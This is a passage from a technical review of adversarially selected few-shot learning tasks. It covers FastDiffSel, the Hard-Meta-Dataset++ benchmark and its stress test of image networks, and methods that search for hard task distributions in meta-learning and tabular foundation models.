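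A conventional gradient search would repeat this computation at every step until the weights settle, whereas FastDiffSel does it only once. Greedy search was also fast enough on the small pools that Agarwal and colleagues used. With MetaOptNet-SVM, a 1-shot sweep took about 3 minutes, or less than a tenth of a second for each support set.

The two findings are therefore compatible. A weighted search can be slower than greedy search when adaptation takes a lot of computation and pools are small, but faster when the model uses prototypes and one gradient step is enough.

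Basu and colleagues encountered the same cost when they considered R2D2, which fits its classifier by ridge regression. If X is a table with one row for each pool image and Y contains the labels, the classifier's weights are

Xᵀ (XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹ Y,

where λ is now the strength of the penalty on large weights and I is the identity matrix. The matrix to invert has one row and one column for each image. For a pool of 50,000, it has 2.5 billion entries, and Basu and colleagues reject the method as infeasible.

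The cost comes from this particular formula, which suits small support sets. A standard identity gives the same weights as

(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀY,

where the matrix to invert has one row and one column for each dimension of the embedding. For the small vision transformer, that is 384 by 384, however large the pool is. Selection weights fit into this version as well. FastDiffSel could therefore probably use ridge regression on large pools, although each adaptation would still cost more than computing prototypes.

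### Other objectives and selecting models

Basu and colleagues also tested whether FastDiffSel needs the query loss. They replaced it with a measure of how much the support and query sets differ, based on *Task2Vec* (Achille, Lam and colleagues, 2019). Task2Vec represents a task as a vector by passing its images through a fixed network and recording how sensitive the network's predictions are to each weight. Each entry in the vector is the average squared gradient of a label's log-probability with respect to one weight, so the vector is the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix.

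Achille and colleagues used these vectors to choose a suitable pre-trained network for a new task without trying every network on it. Basu and colleagues used them in the opposite way. They looked for selection weights that made the vector of the weighted pool as different as possible from the vector of the query set, as measured by the mean squared difference. They kept the same ascent step and projection, and selected 600 tasks from each collection in Meta-Dataset, with varying numbers of classes and shots. Accuracy on these tasks was as follows:

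| Collection | Query loss (%) | Task2Vec difference (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MS-COCO | 21.06 | 43.1 |
| Road signs | 11.4 | 39.2 |
| ImageNet | 30.5 | 51.3 |
| Omniglot | 43.8 | 49.2 |
| Aircraft | 29.7 | 43.2 |
| Birds | 67.1 | 78.1 |
| Textures | 66.5 | 76.4 |
| Line drawings | 8.2 | 32.1 |
| Fungi | 25.7 | 39.2 |
| Flowers | 83.5 | 89.3 |

The query loss led to harder tasks in every collection, by 5 to 28 percentage points. A support set can differ from the queries without making the model misclassify them, for example if the images of every class differ from their queries in the same way. The query loss responds only to differences that bring queries closer to the wrong prototypes. It also takes less compute, because Task2Vec has to calculate gradients for the network's own weights.

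The table also shows that the search had little effect on accuracy in some collections. Accuracy on the flower tasks was still 83.5%. One possible reason is that the search has less choice when classes are small and support sets are large. In the earlier example of a Meta-Dataset task with 60 images per class, 10 go into the query set, and the search must choose an average of 25 of the remaining 50 for the support set, so it can't pick only the worst few.

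Combining FastDiffSel with Bennequin and colleagues' semantic task sampler shows how the choice of images compares with the choice of classes. Selecting the support images lowered accuracy from 42.0% to 24.3% in the quarter of tasks with the most closely related classes, and from 62.7% to 33.1% in the quarter with the most distant classes. The gap between the two quarters shrank from 20.7 to 8.8 points, so even dissimilar classes became hard to tell apart when the images were badly chosen. The true effect may be larger, because the figures without selection are probably for 1-shot tasks despite their 5-shot label.

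A search that relies on one model may also find weaknesses specific to that model. *Roboflow100-VL* raises the same objection to Madan and colleagues' method, because the examples that most help one detector may not be the best for another. Basu and colleagues ran FastDiffSel with five vision transformers that differed in size and pretraining. Some had learned from labelled ImageNet photographs, others from unlabelled ones, and one from images with captions. In each collection, the networks' accuracy on the selected tasks differed by at most five points.

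FastDiffSel therefore works about equally well with any of these networks as the selecting model. But the similar accuracies don't show that the networks selected the same images, because different images could be harmful to each network. To find out whether a support set chosen with one model is also hard for others, researchers have to test those models on it.

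## Hard-Meta-Dataset++: the benchmark and its results

Basu and colleagues used FastDiffSel to build Hard-Meta-Dataset++, a benchmark of 2,400 difficult tasks. They then compared the accuracy of 13 pretrained networks on the Meta-Dataset part of the benchmark with their accuracy on random Meta-Dataset tasks. Every network was roughly 20 to 30 percentage points less accurate on the difficult tasks, so these tasks were also hard for networks that had not been used to select them.

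### What the benchmark contains

The benchmark has 200 tasks from each of 12 image collections. Nine of these are the Meta-Dataset collections other than ImageNet, which Basu and colleagues left out because so many networks are pretrained on it. Meta-Dataset allows only 712 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes for training (*Exploring Efficient Few-shot Adaptation for Vision Transformers*, 2023), but a network pretrained on the full dataset has already been trained on the test classes.

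The other three collections are ORBIT, CURE-OR and ObjectNet, whose images vary in the ways everyday photographs do. The ORBIT tasks use its test set of 1,198 phone videos of 158 objects. CURE-OR shows objects from five viewpoints, and ObjectNet has 50,000 images of 313 kinds of object in varied positions and settings.

Tasks from these three collections are 5-way 5-shot. For the Meta-Dataset tasks, Basu and colleagues ran the ordinary task generator, recorded how many classes and support images each task had, and used FastDiffSel to build hard tasks of the same sizes. The hard tasks therefore have the same mix of sizes as random ones, so having more classes or fewer examples can't explain the lower scores.

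The selecting model was a small vision transformer (ViT-S). It was first trained on unlabelled ImageNet images with DINO, a method that trains a network to give matching outputs for different crops of the same picture, and then on 100,000 few-shot tasks built from ImageNet's training classes. Its accuracy on selected tasks from the nine Meta-Dataset collections averages 39.7%. The lowest score, 8.2% on line drawings, is about 50 points below the model's accuracy on random tasks. Guessing gives about 5% on average if every number of classes from 5 to 50 is equally likely, so the model does little better than guessing on line drawings.

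The benchmark is only for testing and places no limits on a network's pretraining. Basu and colleagues ask researchers to report average accuracy for each collection, with a 95% confidence interval, next to the ordinary Meta-Dataset scores. A result is thus an average over hard tasks rather than a worst-case accuracy.

### The stress test

The 13 networks all date from 2022 or earlier:

| Network | Pretraining images | Pretraining method |
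|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ResNet-34, ResNet-50, ResNet-101 | ImageNet | Class labels |
| ViT-S, ViT-B | ImageNet | Class labels |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k | Class labels |
| ResNet-50, ViT-S, ViT-B | ImageNet | DINO, without labels |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k | BEiT, without labels |
| ResNet-50, ViT-B | Captioned images | CLIP, matching images to captions |

ResNets are convolutional networks, an older design than vision transformers. ViT-B is a larger vision transformer than ViT-S. ImageNet-21k extends ImageNet to about 21,000 classes. BEiT trains a network to predict hidden parts of an image.

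Each network adapted to the tasks both by computing prototypes and by fine-tuning all its weights. Basu and colleagues chose the learning rate for fine-tuning on separate hard tasks, five from each collection, so the poor results don't come from a learning rate that suits only ordinary tasks.

Basu and colleagues report a typical accuracy loss of 20 to 25 points in some parts of their paper and 20 to 30 in others. In a second version of the test, which used only 5-way 5-shot tasks, the loss was about 30 points with both adaptation methods. Using 600 tasks per collection instead of 200 did not change the ranking of the networks.

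Accuracy fell more with fine-tuning than with prototypes. The ViT-B pretrained on ImageNet-21k, the strongest network on ordinary Meta-Dataset tasks, lost about 30 points with fine-tuning and about 20 with prototypes. Fine-tuning may still have been more accurate on the hard tasks, but any advantage it had on random tasks shrank by about ten points.

The way fine-tuning works suggests a reason. *Strong Baselines for Parameter Efficient Few-Shot Fine-tuning* (Basu, Massiceti and colleagues, 2023) describes the recipe, which comes from earlier work by Hu and colleagues. Fine-tuning trains the network to classify copies of the support images, with shifted positions and altered colours, using the prototypes of the originals. If every support image of an aeroplane shows it in the sky, so does every copy. The network can then come to rely more on the sky, and nothing in the fine-tuning corrects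 this if the queries show aeroplanes on the ground.

CLIP's ViT-B held up best. It ranked sixth on ordinary Meta-Dataset tasks but first on the hard ones when fine-tuned. On the 5-way 5-shot version, it again ranked first with fine-tuning and ranked second with prototypes. Basu and colleagues suggest that pretraining on a large collection of captioned images may make networks more robust to difficult tasks. The model used to select the hard tasks was trained on ImageNet, as were 11 of the 13 tested networks. CLIP was not, so the choice of that model may also have helped it.

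The source of CLIP's training data is less certain than the paper implies. Basu and colleagues name YFCC100M, a public collection of photographs. *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users* (Massiceti, Longden and colleagues, 2023) instead lists WIT, a closed collection, as the training data of OpenAI's CLIP models. The two papers share an author, and the later one examines CLIP's training data in much more detail.

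On the three added collections, the best networks were as follows:

| Collection | Best with prototypes | Best with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| CURE-OR | CLIP ViT-B, by more than 4 points | CLIP ResNet-50 |
| ObjectNet | CLIP ViT-B, by more than 15 points | CLIP ViT-B |
| ORBIT | ViT-B pretrained on ImageNet | ViT-S and ViT-B pretrained on ImageNet |

These comparisons cover only selected tasks, so they rank the networks but don't show how much the search lowered each one's accuracy. CLIP's large lead on ObjectNet may have little to do with harmful support sets. *DINOv3* (2025) compares newer networks on ObjectNet using classifiers trained on all of ImageNet, where a few bad examples can't matter much. The best networks trained on captioned images did better there than the best ones trained on class labels. CLIP may be good at recognising objects in unusual positions and settings, whatever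 the support set.

CLIP's weaker showing on ORBIT also fits its results on ordinary tests. Massiceti and colleagues tested 25 versions of CLIP without labelled examples, by comparing each image with the names of the possible classes. Accuracy was 15 points lower on images taken by blind and low-vision people than on images from the web. On ORBIT's uncluttered frames, the models identified 58.9% of objects that everyone uses, such as keys, but only 41.8% of those that assist blind people, such as guide canes. Poor lighting and partly hidden objects also lowered accuracy. Larger models and larger training sets narrowed but never closed the gap between the two kinds of image.

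Support sets can help as well as harm. When Massiceti and colleagues gave CLIP five labelled images of each object and classified by prototypes, CLIP was more accurate than without examples, and the accuracy gap between the two kinds of object shrank. They caution that this works only in some scenarios. They drew the examples at random, so the result doesn't show how CLIP would do with an unlucky set.

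### Why the selected tasks are hard

Basu and colleagues propose that the selected tasks are hard because the support images look different from the queries. To test this, they ran FastDiffSel twice on the same query sets, once to raise the query loss and once to lower it. They then used the annotations in three collections to compare the difficult support sets with the easy ones.

The CURE-OR analysis used 200 query sets that showed objects only from the front or back. The easy support sets contained more front and back views, while most images in the difficult ones were side views. If the five viewpoints are equally common and two of them are sides, random support sets would have 40% side views on average, so the difficult sets had more than expected by chance.

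For each flaw annotated in ORBIT, such as blur, Basu and colleagues measured the difference between the shares of support and query images that had it. The difference was larger in difficult tasks than in easy ones. This comparison is harder to interpret than the one for CURE-OR. A 5-way 5-shot support set has only 25 images, so even a random one would differ from its queries by chance. The difficult sets may match the queries worse than random sets do, or the easy sets may match them unusually well. Scoring random support sets in the same way would show which explanation is right.

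The third comparison used full photographs from MS-COCO, with query images containing one, two, four, six or ten objects. The difficult support sets differed greatly from the queries in their number of objects. This difference can't explain why the benchmark's own MS-COCO tasks are difficult, because Meta-Dataset crops each MS-COCO image to a single object.

Comparing easy and difficult sets shows only that mismatches accompany difficulty. In the tasks that Basu and colleagues built by rule, forcing a viewpoint mismatch lowered accuracy. Together, the two experiments make a good case that viewpoint is one cause of difficulty in CURE-OR, but they don't show how much of the difficulty it accounts for. Researchers could measure this by repeating the search with only front and back views in the pool. If accuracy fell almost as far, viewpoint would be a minor cause.

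The Meta-Dataset tasks make up three-quarters of the benchmark and have no such annotations. For these, the evidence is a handful of examples that Basu and colleagues picked at random and inspected by eye:

| Task from | Accuracy | Visible difference between support and query images |
|---|---|---|
| Road signs | 15% | Almost no light in one class's support images |
| Aircraft | 21% | Aeroplanes in the sky in the support set, on the ground in the queries |
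| Fungi | 23% | Vegetation behind one class in every support image but only one query |
| ImageNet (not in the benchmark) | 20% | Different viewpoints and backgrounds, and several objects in one class's support images |

These differences could plausibly make the tasks hard, but a person who already knows that a task is hard will tend to look for a difference and may well find one. It would be fairer to inspect a mixture of hard and random tasks without knowing which is which. Basu and colleagues describe annotating the Meta-Dataset tasks as the next step. They don't report checking whether the selected images are labelled correctly.

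Evidence from outside the benchmark supports the idea that viewpoint affects even CLIP, the network that did best on the hard tasks. *Not all Views are Created Equal* (2024) trained a simple classifier on CLIP's embeddings and tested it on objects seen from different angles. In one collection, accuracy was 89.6% for common viewpoints, and 74.0% and 63.2% for two kinds of unusual or ambiguous ones. However, this experiment tested awkward images rather than a mismatch within a small task.

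*A Challenging Benchmark for Low-Resource Learning* (2023) describes Hard-Bench, which selects small training sets by a similar principle. It picks the examples on which a trained predictor has the highest loss or the largest gradient. These training sets looked very different from the data as a whole, and in one of them more than half the images had white backgrounds. Hard-Bench therefore also selected unrepresentative images, although it measured the difficulty of single examples rather than the loss on a query set.

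The number of classes is not the main cause of difficulty. Basu and colleagues compared 200 searched tasks with the 200 lowest-scoring tasks out of 10,000 random ones, and the searched tasks had fewer classes in every Meta-Dataset collection. This was almost inevitable, because the searched tasks match ordinary tasks in size, whereas the lowest-scoring random tasks tend to have many classes. The 5-way 5-shot version of the stress test is more convincing, because every task has five classes and the networks still scored about 30 points lower on the selected tasks.

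The search also does not depend on similar classes. Adding it to the semantic task sampler removed 58% or 59% of the accuracy in every quarter, including the one with the most distant classes, when measured against Bennequin and colleagues' own 5-shot results. The two sources of difficulty thus seem to act largely independently. Similar classes lower the starting accuracy, and a harmful choice of support images then removes about the same fraction of what is left.

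### Attempts to make the networks more robust

Basu and colleagues tried four remedies on the Meta-Dataset part of the benchmark, and none recovered more than a small part of the lost accuracy.

The first was further training on few-shot tasks. They trained four of the pretrained networks on tasks from ImageNet's training classes, using prototypes. Hu and colleagues had found that this raises accuracy on ordinary Meta-Dataset tasks, but all four networks still lost 20 to 30 points on the hard ones. The extra training made one of the four, the ViT-S pretrained with DINO, the same kind of network as the selecting model, for which the tasks were certain to be hard. The real test is therefore the other three: a ViT-B and a ResNet-50 pretrained with DINO, and a ViT-B pretrained with labels.

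They also trained a ViT-S, pretrained with DINO, on 10,000 hard tasks selected by FastDiffSel and 10,000 random ones. Agarwal and colleagues had earlier trained a network on hard tasks found by greedy search. Compared with the ordinary version, the ViT-S's accuracy on hard tasks rose by at most 0.9 points (on road signs and line drawings) and fell by at most 1.5 (on Omniglot). The average change over all ten Meta-Dataset collections was almost exactly zero.

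This agrees with Agarwal and colleagues' finding that such training doesn't help with new classes, and extends it to a larger network and far more varied images. Basu and colleagues call the result preliminary. The network was trained on only 20,000 tasks, a fifth as many as the selecting model, and they tried just one way of mixing hard and random tasks.

The third remedy, transductive fine-tuning, uses the query images during adaptation, though not their labels. It minimises the usual loss on the support set plus the average entropy of the predictions on the queries. The entropy of a prediction is

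H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ,

where pₖ is the probability that the model gives to class k. Entropy is zero when the model puts all its probability on one class, so the extra term pushes the model towards confident predictions.

Transductive fine-tuning works well on ordinary tasks. *A Baseline for Few-Shot Image Classification* (2019) reports that it beat the best earlier results on eight of Meta-Dataset's ten collections. On Omniglot, its accuracy was 82.1%, compared with 80.7% for ordinary fine-tuning. But Basu and colleagues found no clear benefit on the hard tasks.

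The failing support set in the nine-set example shows why making the model more confident may not help. With A at 1.75 and B at 0.75, the model gives the A query a 12% probability of belonging to A and 88% of belonging to B. The easiest way to lower the entropy is to raise the 88% towards 100%, which makes the query loss worse. The entropy term improves predictions only if the model is already mostly right or the queries form clear groups that move the boundary to the right place. Basu and colleagues tested only this simple version, and more elaborate transductive methods might behave differently.

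Adapters, which are small trainable parts added to a network whose original weights stay fixed, were the only remedy that helped. Basu and colleagues tested the design from *Exploring Efficient Few-shot Adaptation for Vision Transformers* with seven vision transformers. It generally did slightly better on the hard tasks than fine-tuning the whole network. They chart the difference but don't give its size.

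A small gain like this may have nothing to do with hard tasks. Basu, Massiceti and colleagues tested a slightly simplified version of the same design on random tasks from the nine Meta-Dataset collections, where it averaged 78.1%, compared with 77.5% for full fine-tuning. Adapters would need a clearly larger lead on hard tasks than on random ones to show that they protect against harmful support sets.

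Other ways of training only part of a network did even better on random tasks. Adjusting only the normalisation layers, which rescale the network's internal signals and hold less than 0.1% of its weights, gave 79.1%. Adding a scaling factor for each entry in the attention matrices, which control how information passes between parts of the image, gave 79.4%. Basu, Massiceti and colleagues didn't test either method on the hard tasks, although their paper appeared in the same year as the benchmark and has the same first author.

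### What later work has tested

No published work from 2025 or 2026 appears to use Hard-Meta-Dataset++ or to test newer image networks on few-shot tasks chosen by search. Basu and colleagues said they would release the code and tasks once a conference accepted their paper, but it is unclear whether they did. Without the tasks, other researchers can't repeat the comparison exactly.

Researchers still use Meta-Dataset, but with random tasks. *Few-shot Classification as Multi-instance Verification* (2025) extends it with further collections, such as photographs of food, and draws 600 random tasks from each. It leaves out ImageNet for the same reason as Hard-Meta-Dataset++. *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* (2026) classifies by prototypes with CLIP's ViT-B, the network that did well on the hard tasks. Its average accuracy rises from 43.4% with one support image per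 class to 73.5% with 16. This average doesn't measure how far accuracy would fall with the most harmful 16 images.

*Reliable Few-shot Learning under Dual Noises* (2025) proposes DETA++, a method meant to reduce the influence of bad support images. It tests DETA++ on ordinary Meta-Dataset tasks and on tasks polluted with images from outside the task's classes. Hard-Meta-Dataset++ would be a more demanding test because its support images, apart from any labelling errors, belong to the right classes, and a search selected them because together they harm performance.

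Better networks might also solve part of the problem. *DINOv3* reports 79.0% on ObjectNet with its largest network, 13 points more than DINOv2, and large gains on sketches and other unusual renderings. If embeddings depend less on viewpoint and background, a support set of side views should do less harm. But the reported accuracy comes from a classifier trained on all of ImageNet, more than a million images, so it doesn't show what happens when a search picks the five worst images to learn from.

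The most direct successor, *Benchmarking Spurious Bias in Few-Shot Image Classifiers*, starts instead from a suspected cause of difficulty. It introduces FewSTAB, a program that builds difficult tasks around attributes such as colour or background. A captioning model first describes every image in the test set, and the program keeps the nouns and adjectives as attributes. It then picks classes at random and assigns each one an attribute that only some of its images have.

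Suppose the program assigns "blue" to vases and "green" to bowls. Every vase in the support set is then blue and not green, and every bowl is green and not blue. The queries reverse this as far as the available images allow, with green vases and blue bowls. A classifier that has learned to tell the classes apart by colour will misclassify these queries.

FewSTAB doesn't use a model's query loss to select tasks, so it doesn't tailor them to one network's weaknesses. Each of its tasks also has a named difference between the support and query images, which most of Hard-Meta-Dataset++ lacks. The captions can be wrong, as when the captioning model reports a duck in a picture of another bird. Like any rule, FewSTAB can test only for causes that can be put into words, in this case by a captioning model. It could be combined with FastDiffSel by captioning the support sets that FastDiffSel selects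 and checking which attributes distinguish them from their queries.

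## Searching for hard distributions of tasks

Hard-Meta-Dataset++ is a fixed list of 2,400 tasks, each built around one query set. Other researchers have searched for hard task distributions, which can generate any number of new tasks. A hard distribution may also be easier to interpret than a hard support set, because its settings describe what the tasks have in common, such as a large number of classes. Most of these researchers want to train more robust models. They shift the distribution towards tasks on which the model does badly, train the model on those tasks, and repeat. The search can also be used alone to test a trained model.

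### Average, worst task and worst fraction

Suppose that a model has these losses on ten tasks:

0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9, 1.6, 2.5.

Ordinary meta-learning minimises the average loss, which is 0.80. The worst-task objective counts only the highest loss, 2.5. Conditional value at risk lies between the two and averages the losses over the worst 1 − α fraction of tasks. With α = 0.5, it averages the five highest losses, giving 1.26, and with α = 0.8, it averages the top two, giving 2.05. Fu and colleagues' average over the ten worst of 500 tasks is the same measure with α = 0.98, applied to accuracy.

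All of these can be written as a search for a distribution. Give each task i a probability pᵢ and look for the probabilities that

maximise Σ pᵢ · lossᵢ, where the pᵢ add up to 1 and none exceeds a cap c.

The cap determines which objective results:

| Objective | Cap c | Distribution found | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.1 | 0.1 on every task | 0.80 |
| Worst half | 0.2 | 0.2 on each of the five hardest tasks | 1.26 |
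| Worst fifth | 0.5 | 0.5 on each of the two hardest tasks | 2.05 |
| Worst task | 1 | 1 on the hardest task | 2.50 |

Without an effective cap on the probability of each task, the hardest distribution puts all its probability on the hardest task. Searching over distributions therefore finds something new only if a constraint forces the distribution to spread its probability over several tasks.

### Weights on a fixed list

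The simplest version searches over weights on a list of known tasks. Collins, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2020), in *Task-Robust Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*, sorted few-shot tasks into groups, such as all the tasks built from one alphabet. (They call each group a task.) Their method changes the objective by which MAML learns its starting weights w. It solves

min over w, max over p, of Σ pᵢ Fᵢ(w),

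where Fᵢ(w) is the average query loss on group i after the network takes one gradient step on the support set. The only constraint is that the pᵢ are non-negative and add up to 1, so this is the worst-task objective applied to groups.

The optimiser is projected gradient descent-ascent. In each round it draws a few groups, changes w to lower the weighted loss and changes p to raise it. The slope of the weighted loss with respect to pᵢ is Fᵢ, so each group's weight grows by an amount proportional to its loss. A projection then subtracts the same amount from every weight, without letting any fall below zero, so that the weights add up to 1 again. In the ten-task example, a step of size 0.1 from equal weights raises the weight of the hardest task from 0.10 to 0.27 and lowers that of the easiest to 0.04. If the model stayed fixed, further steps would move all the weight to the hardest task. But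 the model improves on that task during training, so the weight can move to other tasks.

Collins and colleagues first tested the method on sine curves, where the model sees a few points of a curve and predicts the rest. The training curves mostly had small amplitudes, with a few near the maximum of 5, and the test used 490 groups covering all amplitudes. With five points per curve, ordinary MAML had a mean squared error of 1.02 on average and 3.89 on the worst group. The robust version did slightly worse on average, at 1.09, but much better on the worst group, at 2.82.

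They also used Omniglot's handwritten characters, with 25 alphabets for training and 20 new ones for testing. Accuracy on 20-way 1-shot tasks was as follows:

| Alphabets | Ordinary MAML (%) | Robust version (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Training alphabets, weighted by how often ordinary training draws them | 99.2 | 92.2 |
| Training alphabets, weighted equally | 76.5 | 90.0 |
| Worst training alphabet | 33.9 | 82.4 |
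| New alphabets, average | 67.6 | 74.3 |
| Worst new alphabet | 49.7 | 58.4 |

Ordinary MAML averages 99.2% but scores only 33.9% on one alphabet because of how the training tasks were sampled. The program picked each alphabet in proportion to the number of different tasks it could supply. An alphabet of 50 characters allows about 15 times as many 5-way tasks as one of 30, but about 1.6 million times as many 20-way tasks. The smaller alphabets therefore almost never appeared in 20-way training.

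This also weakens the comparison, because the robust version drew all alphabets equally often. Some, perhaps most, of its advantage may come from equal sampling rather than the search for the worst alphabet. Training ordinary MAML with equal sampling would separate the two effects. The sine experiment doesn't have this problem, since both versions drew the curves the same way.

The robustness partly carried over to new classes, unlike in Agarwal and colleagues' adversarial training. Collins and colleagues prove a bound on the loss for new groups that are mixtures of the training groups. The bound does not cover a new alphabet, because a new alphabet is not such a mixture.

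### A generator that learns which tasks are hard

A list of groups can't cover tasks that vary continuously, so *Robust Fast Adaptation from Adversarially Explicit Task Distribution Generation* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2024) trains a generator over task identifiers. These are the numbers that specify a task, such as the amplitude and phase of a sine curve.

The generator is a normalizing flow, a chain of invertible functions that moves points drawn from a simple distribution to new positions. Where it squeezes points together, tasks become more common, and the exact density follows from how much it stretches or compresses the space. The search variables are the flow's parameters φ. The constraint limits the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, between the original distribution p₀ and the generated one:

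maximise the average loss under p_φ, subject to KL(p₀ ‖ p_φ) ≤ δ.

In practice, Wang and colleagues replace the limit with a penalty of λ times the divergence. The generator and the model take gradient steps in turn. For the generator's step, they draw K tasks τ₁, …, τ_K and estimate the gradient of the loss term as

(1/K) Σ (lossₖ − average loss) · ∇ ln p_φ(τₖ).

Tasks with above-average loss become more probable and the others less so. This method, called REINFORCE, needs only the loss on each sampled task, so it doesn't have to differentiate through the process that creates the task.

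The experiments included sine curves and two mechanical systems, a pendulum of varying mass and length and an acrobot, which is a two-part pendulum with varying masses. For the mechanical systems, the model saw ten examples of how the system moves and predicted further movements. The average squared errors on the original and generated tasks were as follows:

| Tasks (shape of p₀) | Ordinary MAML, original | Ordinary MAML, generated | Robust version, original | Robust version, generated |
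|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sine (uniform) | 0.499 | 0.508 | 0.459 | 0.405 |
| Sine (normal) | 0.578 | 0.496 | 0.554 | 0.404 |
| Acrobot (uniform) | 0.244 | 0.243 | 0.219 | 0.230 |
| Acrobot (normal) | 0.231 | 0.246 | 0.215 | 0.229 |
| Pendulum (uniform) | 0.648 | 0.672 | 0.627 | 0.660 |
| Pendulum (normal) | 0.596 | 0.664 | 0.586 | 0.635 |

The robust version does better than ordinary MAML throughout, but the generated tasks are not very hard. They raised ordinary MAML's error by at most 11%, and in the second row they lowered it. The average error over the worst half of tasks rose by at most 20%, from 0.715 to 0.861 on the pendulum.

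One likely reason is that the selecting model was the robust version, not ordinary MAML. The generator also kept changing while the model trained on its output. By the end, the robust version did better on generated sine curves than on the original ones. The table therefore shows how well a model performs under a shift it has trained on. A proper stress test would freeze the finished model and train a new generator against it.

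The generator's density is more informative than these averages. For sine curves, the density was higher at amplitudes of 3 to 5 with phases of 0 to 1. For the pendulum, it was low for heavy, long pendulums and light, short ones, which suggests that these are easier to predict. The sine result may partly reflect the scale of the curves, because doubling a curve's amplitude quadruples the squared error if the relative error stays the same. Dividing each error by the variance of its curve would show whether large amplitudes are harder to learn.

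### Tasks that nobody can solve

When Wang and colleagues removed the penalty by setting λ to 0, the generator collapsed onto a diagonal strip of the space of sine tasks. A model trained with it then did very badly on the original distribution. The range of tasks had become too narrow, although each task was still solvable because a few exact points determine a sine curve's amplitude and phase.

In other settings, an unconstrained search can select tasks that nobody can solve. If the labels are random, the support set contains no information about the query labels. With ten equally likely classes, no method can then have an expected loss below ln 10, or about 2.30. A search that rewards high loss will select such a task over a solvable one on which the model has a loss of 1.6, although only the solvable one exposes a weakness. Mislabelled images in a search pool cause the same problem on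 a smaller scale.

One answer is to keep the generated tasks close to a distribution that people trust. This works only if that distribution contains few unsolvable tasks, because the search can still make them more common. The direction of the divergence also matters. KL(p₀ ‖ p_φ) grows when the generator neglects original tasks, but it penalizes new ones only weakly. If half the generated tasks could never occur under p₀ and the other half follow p₀ exactly, the divergence is only ln 2, or about 0.69, whereas the reverse, KL(p_φ ‖ p₀), is infinite. In Wang and colleagues' framework, the flow maps the task space to itself, so it cannot generate tasks outside that space, but other generators may need the stricter reverse divergence.

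Zhan and Anderson (2024), in *Data-Efficient and Robust Task Selection for Meta-Learning*, drop training tasks whose gradient exceeds a threshold, reasoning that wrong labels make a task harder to learn and give it a larger gradient. This suits training on noisy data, but in a stress test it could remove the difficult tasks the test is meant to find, because a difficult task with correct labels can also have a large gradient.

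The other main answer is to score a task by how much better another method does on it. Peroni, Le and Sheinin (2025), in *Robust Tabular Foundation Models*, call this the optimality gap. In theory it is

gap = model's loss − H(y | x),

where H(y | x) is the conditional entropy, the uncertainty about the label y that remains for someone who knows the features x and exactly how the data arose. No predictor can have a lower expected loss. Since this floor is usually unknown, Peroni and colleagues replace it with the lowest loss among several rival methods:

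estimated gap = model's loss − best rival's loss.

No rival can beat the floor in expectation, so the estimated gap is at most the true one. A randomly labelled task has an estimated gap near zero if the model is no more overconfident than its rivals. The rivals learn from the same labelled examples as the model, so a large estimated gap is evidence that those examples contain enough information to do better. A large gap to the theoretical floor isn't, because the floor assumes complete knowledge of how the data were generated.

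The estimate misses solvable tasks on which every rival also fails. Adding rivals of different kinds reduces the number of missed tasks but can't show that none remain.

The ten-task example shows how the two answers work together. Suppose that the hardest task has ten classes with random labels, and the best rival's loss on it is 2.3, a gap of 0.2. On the task with a loss of 1.6, the best rival scores 0.4, a gap of 1.2. On the other eight, the gaps are 0 for the five easiest and then 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2. Peroni and colleagues prove that, under a KL limit, the distribution with the highest average score has the form

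qᵢ ∝ pᵢ · exp(η · scoreᵢ),

where pᵢ is the original probability and a looser limit gives a larger η. With equal original probabilities and a limit of 0.38, the result depends on the score:

| Score | Probability of the random-label task | Probability of the solvable task with loss 1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 40% | 16% |
| Gap | 8% | 43% |

The distance limit alone quadruples the probability of the unsolvable task. The gap lowers that probability below its original 10% and moves it to the task with the most room for improvement.

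### Searching the settings of a synthetic-data generator

Peroni and colleagues used the gap to look for weaknesses in TabPFN V2, a model for tabular data that its developers trained entirely on synthetic tables. TabPFN reads a whole table in which some rows have labels and predicts the missing labels without changing its weights. The labelled rows act as the support set and the others as the query set, although the support set can be far larger than in the image tasks.

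Each synthetic table comes from a small neural network with random weights, which turns random inputs into the table's columns. The search variables are the generator's settings:

- the network's size, in five steps from small to large, its activation function and the distribution of its inputs;
- the average number of features (2 to 200) and classes (2 to 10);
- the shares of categorical features, of ordered categories and of missing values.

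The optimiser, a Tree-structured Parzen Estimator, proposes settings based on the gaps found so far, while still exploring others. Each search tries 100 settings and generates 20 tables for each. With seven rival methods, including the tree-based random forests, XGBoost and CatBoost, a search requires fitting 14,000 models. The 140 fits for each setting are independent, so 140 processor cores can complete them in seconds.

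The 2025 version requires the distribution over the 100 settings to have a minimum entropy, which is equivalent to limiting its KL divergence from the uniform distribution. For instance, if the minimum is half the largest possible entropy, the distribution must be at least as spread out as an equal choice among ten settings. This prevents collapse but doesn't make the tables realistic.

Training TabPFN on 90,000 tables from the hard settings improved its performance on real data. Its average normalised AUC rose from 0.748 to 0.817 on the 74 datasets of the TabPertNet benchmark, and from 0.903 to 0.930 on the 21 datasets of TabArena. AUC measures how well a model ranks examples of one class above those of another, and normalising it gives the worst method on each dataset 0 and the best 1. These gains suggest that the search found at least some weaknesses that matter outside the generator.

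In *RAD-TFM*, Peroni, Le and Sheinin (2026) replace the equal starting probabilities with a reference distribution P fitted to real data from a particular field. They summarise each real table by statistics on its structure, geometry and how easy it is to learn. They search for generator settings whose tables have similar statistics, and mix these settings to match the whole collection as closely as possible. The hard distribution Q must satisfy KL(Q ‖ P) ≤ ρ. This direction of the KL divergence is the strict one, so Q cannot give any probability to a setting that P excludes. They set ρ to a tenth of its maximum.

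They also tested the two parts separately. Over six benchmarks, TabPFN's average unnormalised AUC was 87.80%. It rose to 88.19% after training on the reference distribution alone, 88.18% after the gap search alone and 88.51% with both. The improvement is much smaller than in the normalised scores, and each part contributes about half. On 20 engineering datasets, the gap search alone lowered AUC from 94.02% to 93.86%, while the combination raised it to 94.22%. These differences are small, but they fit the idea that a search without a realistic reference can waste training on the wrong tables.

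### The search as a test

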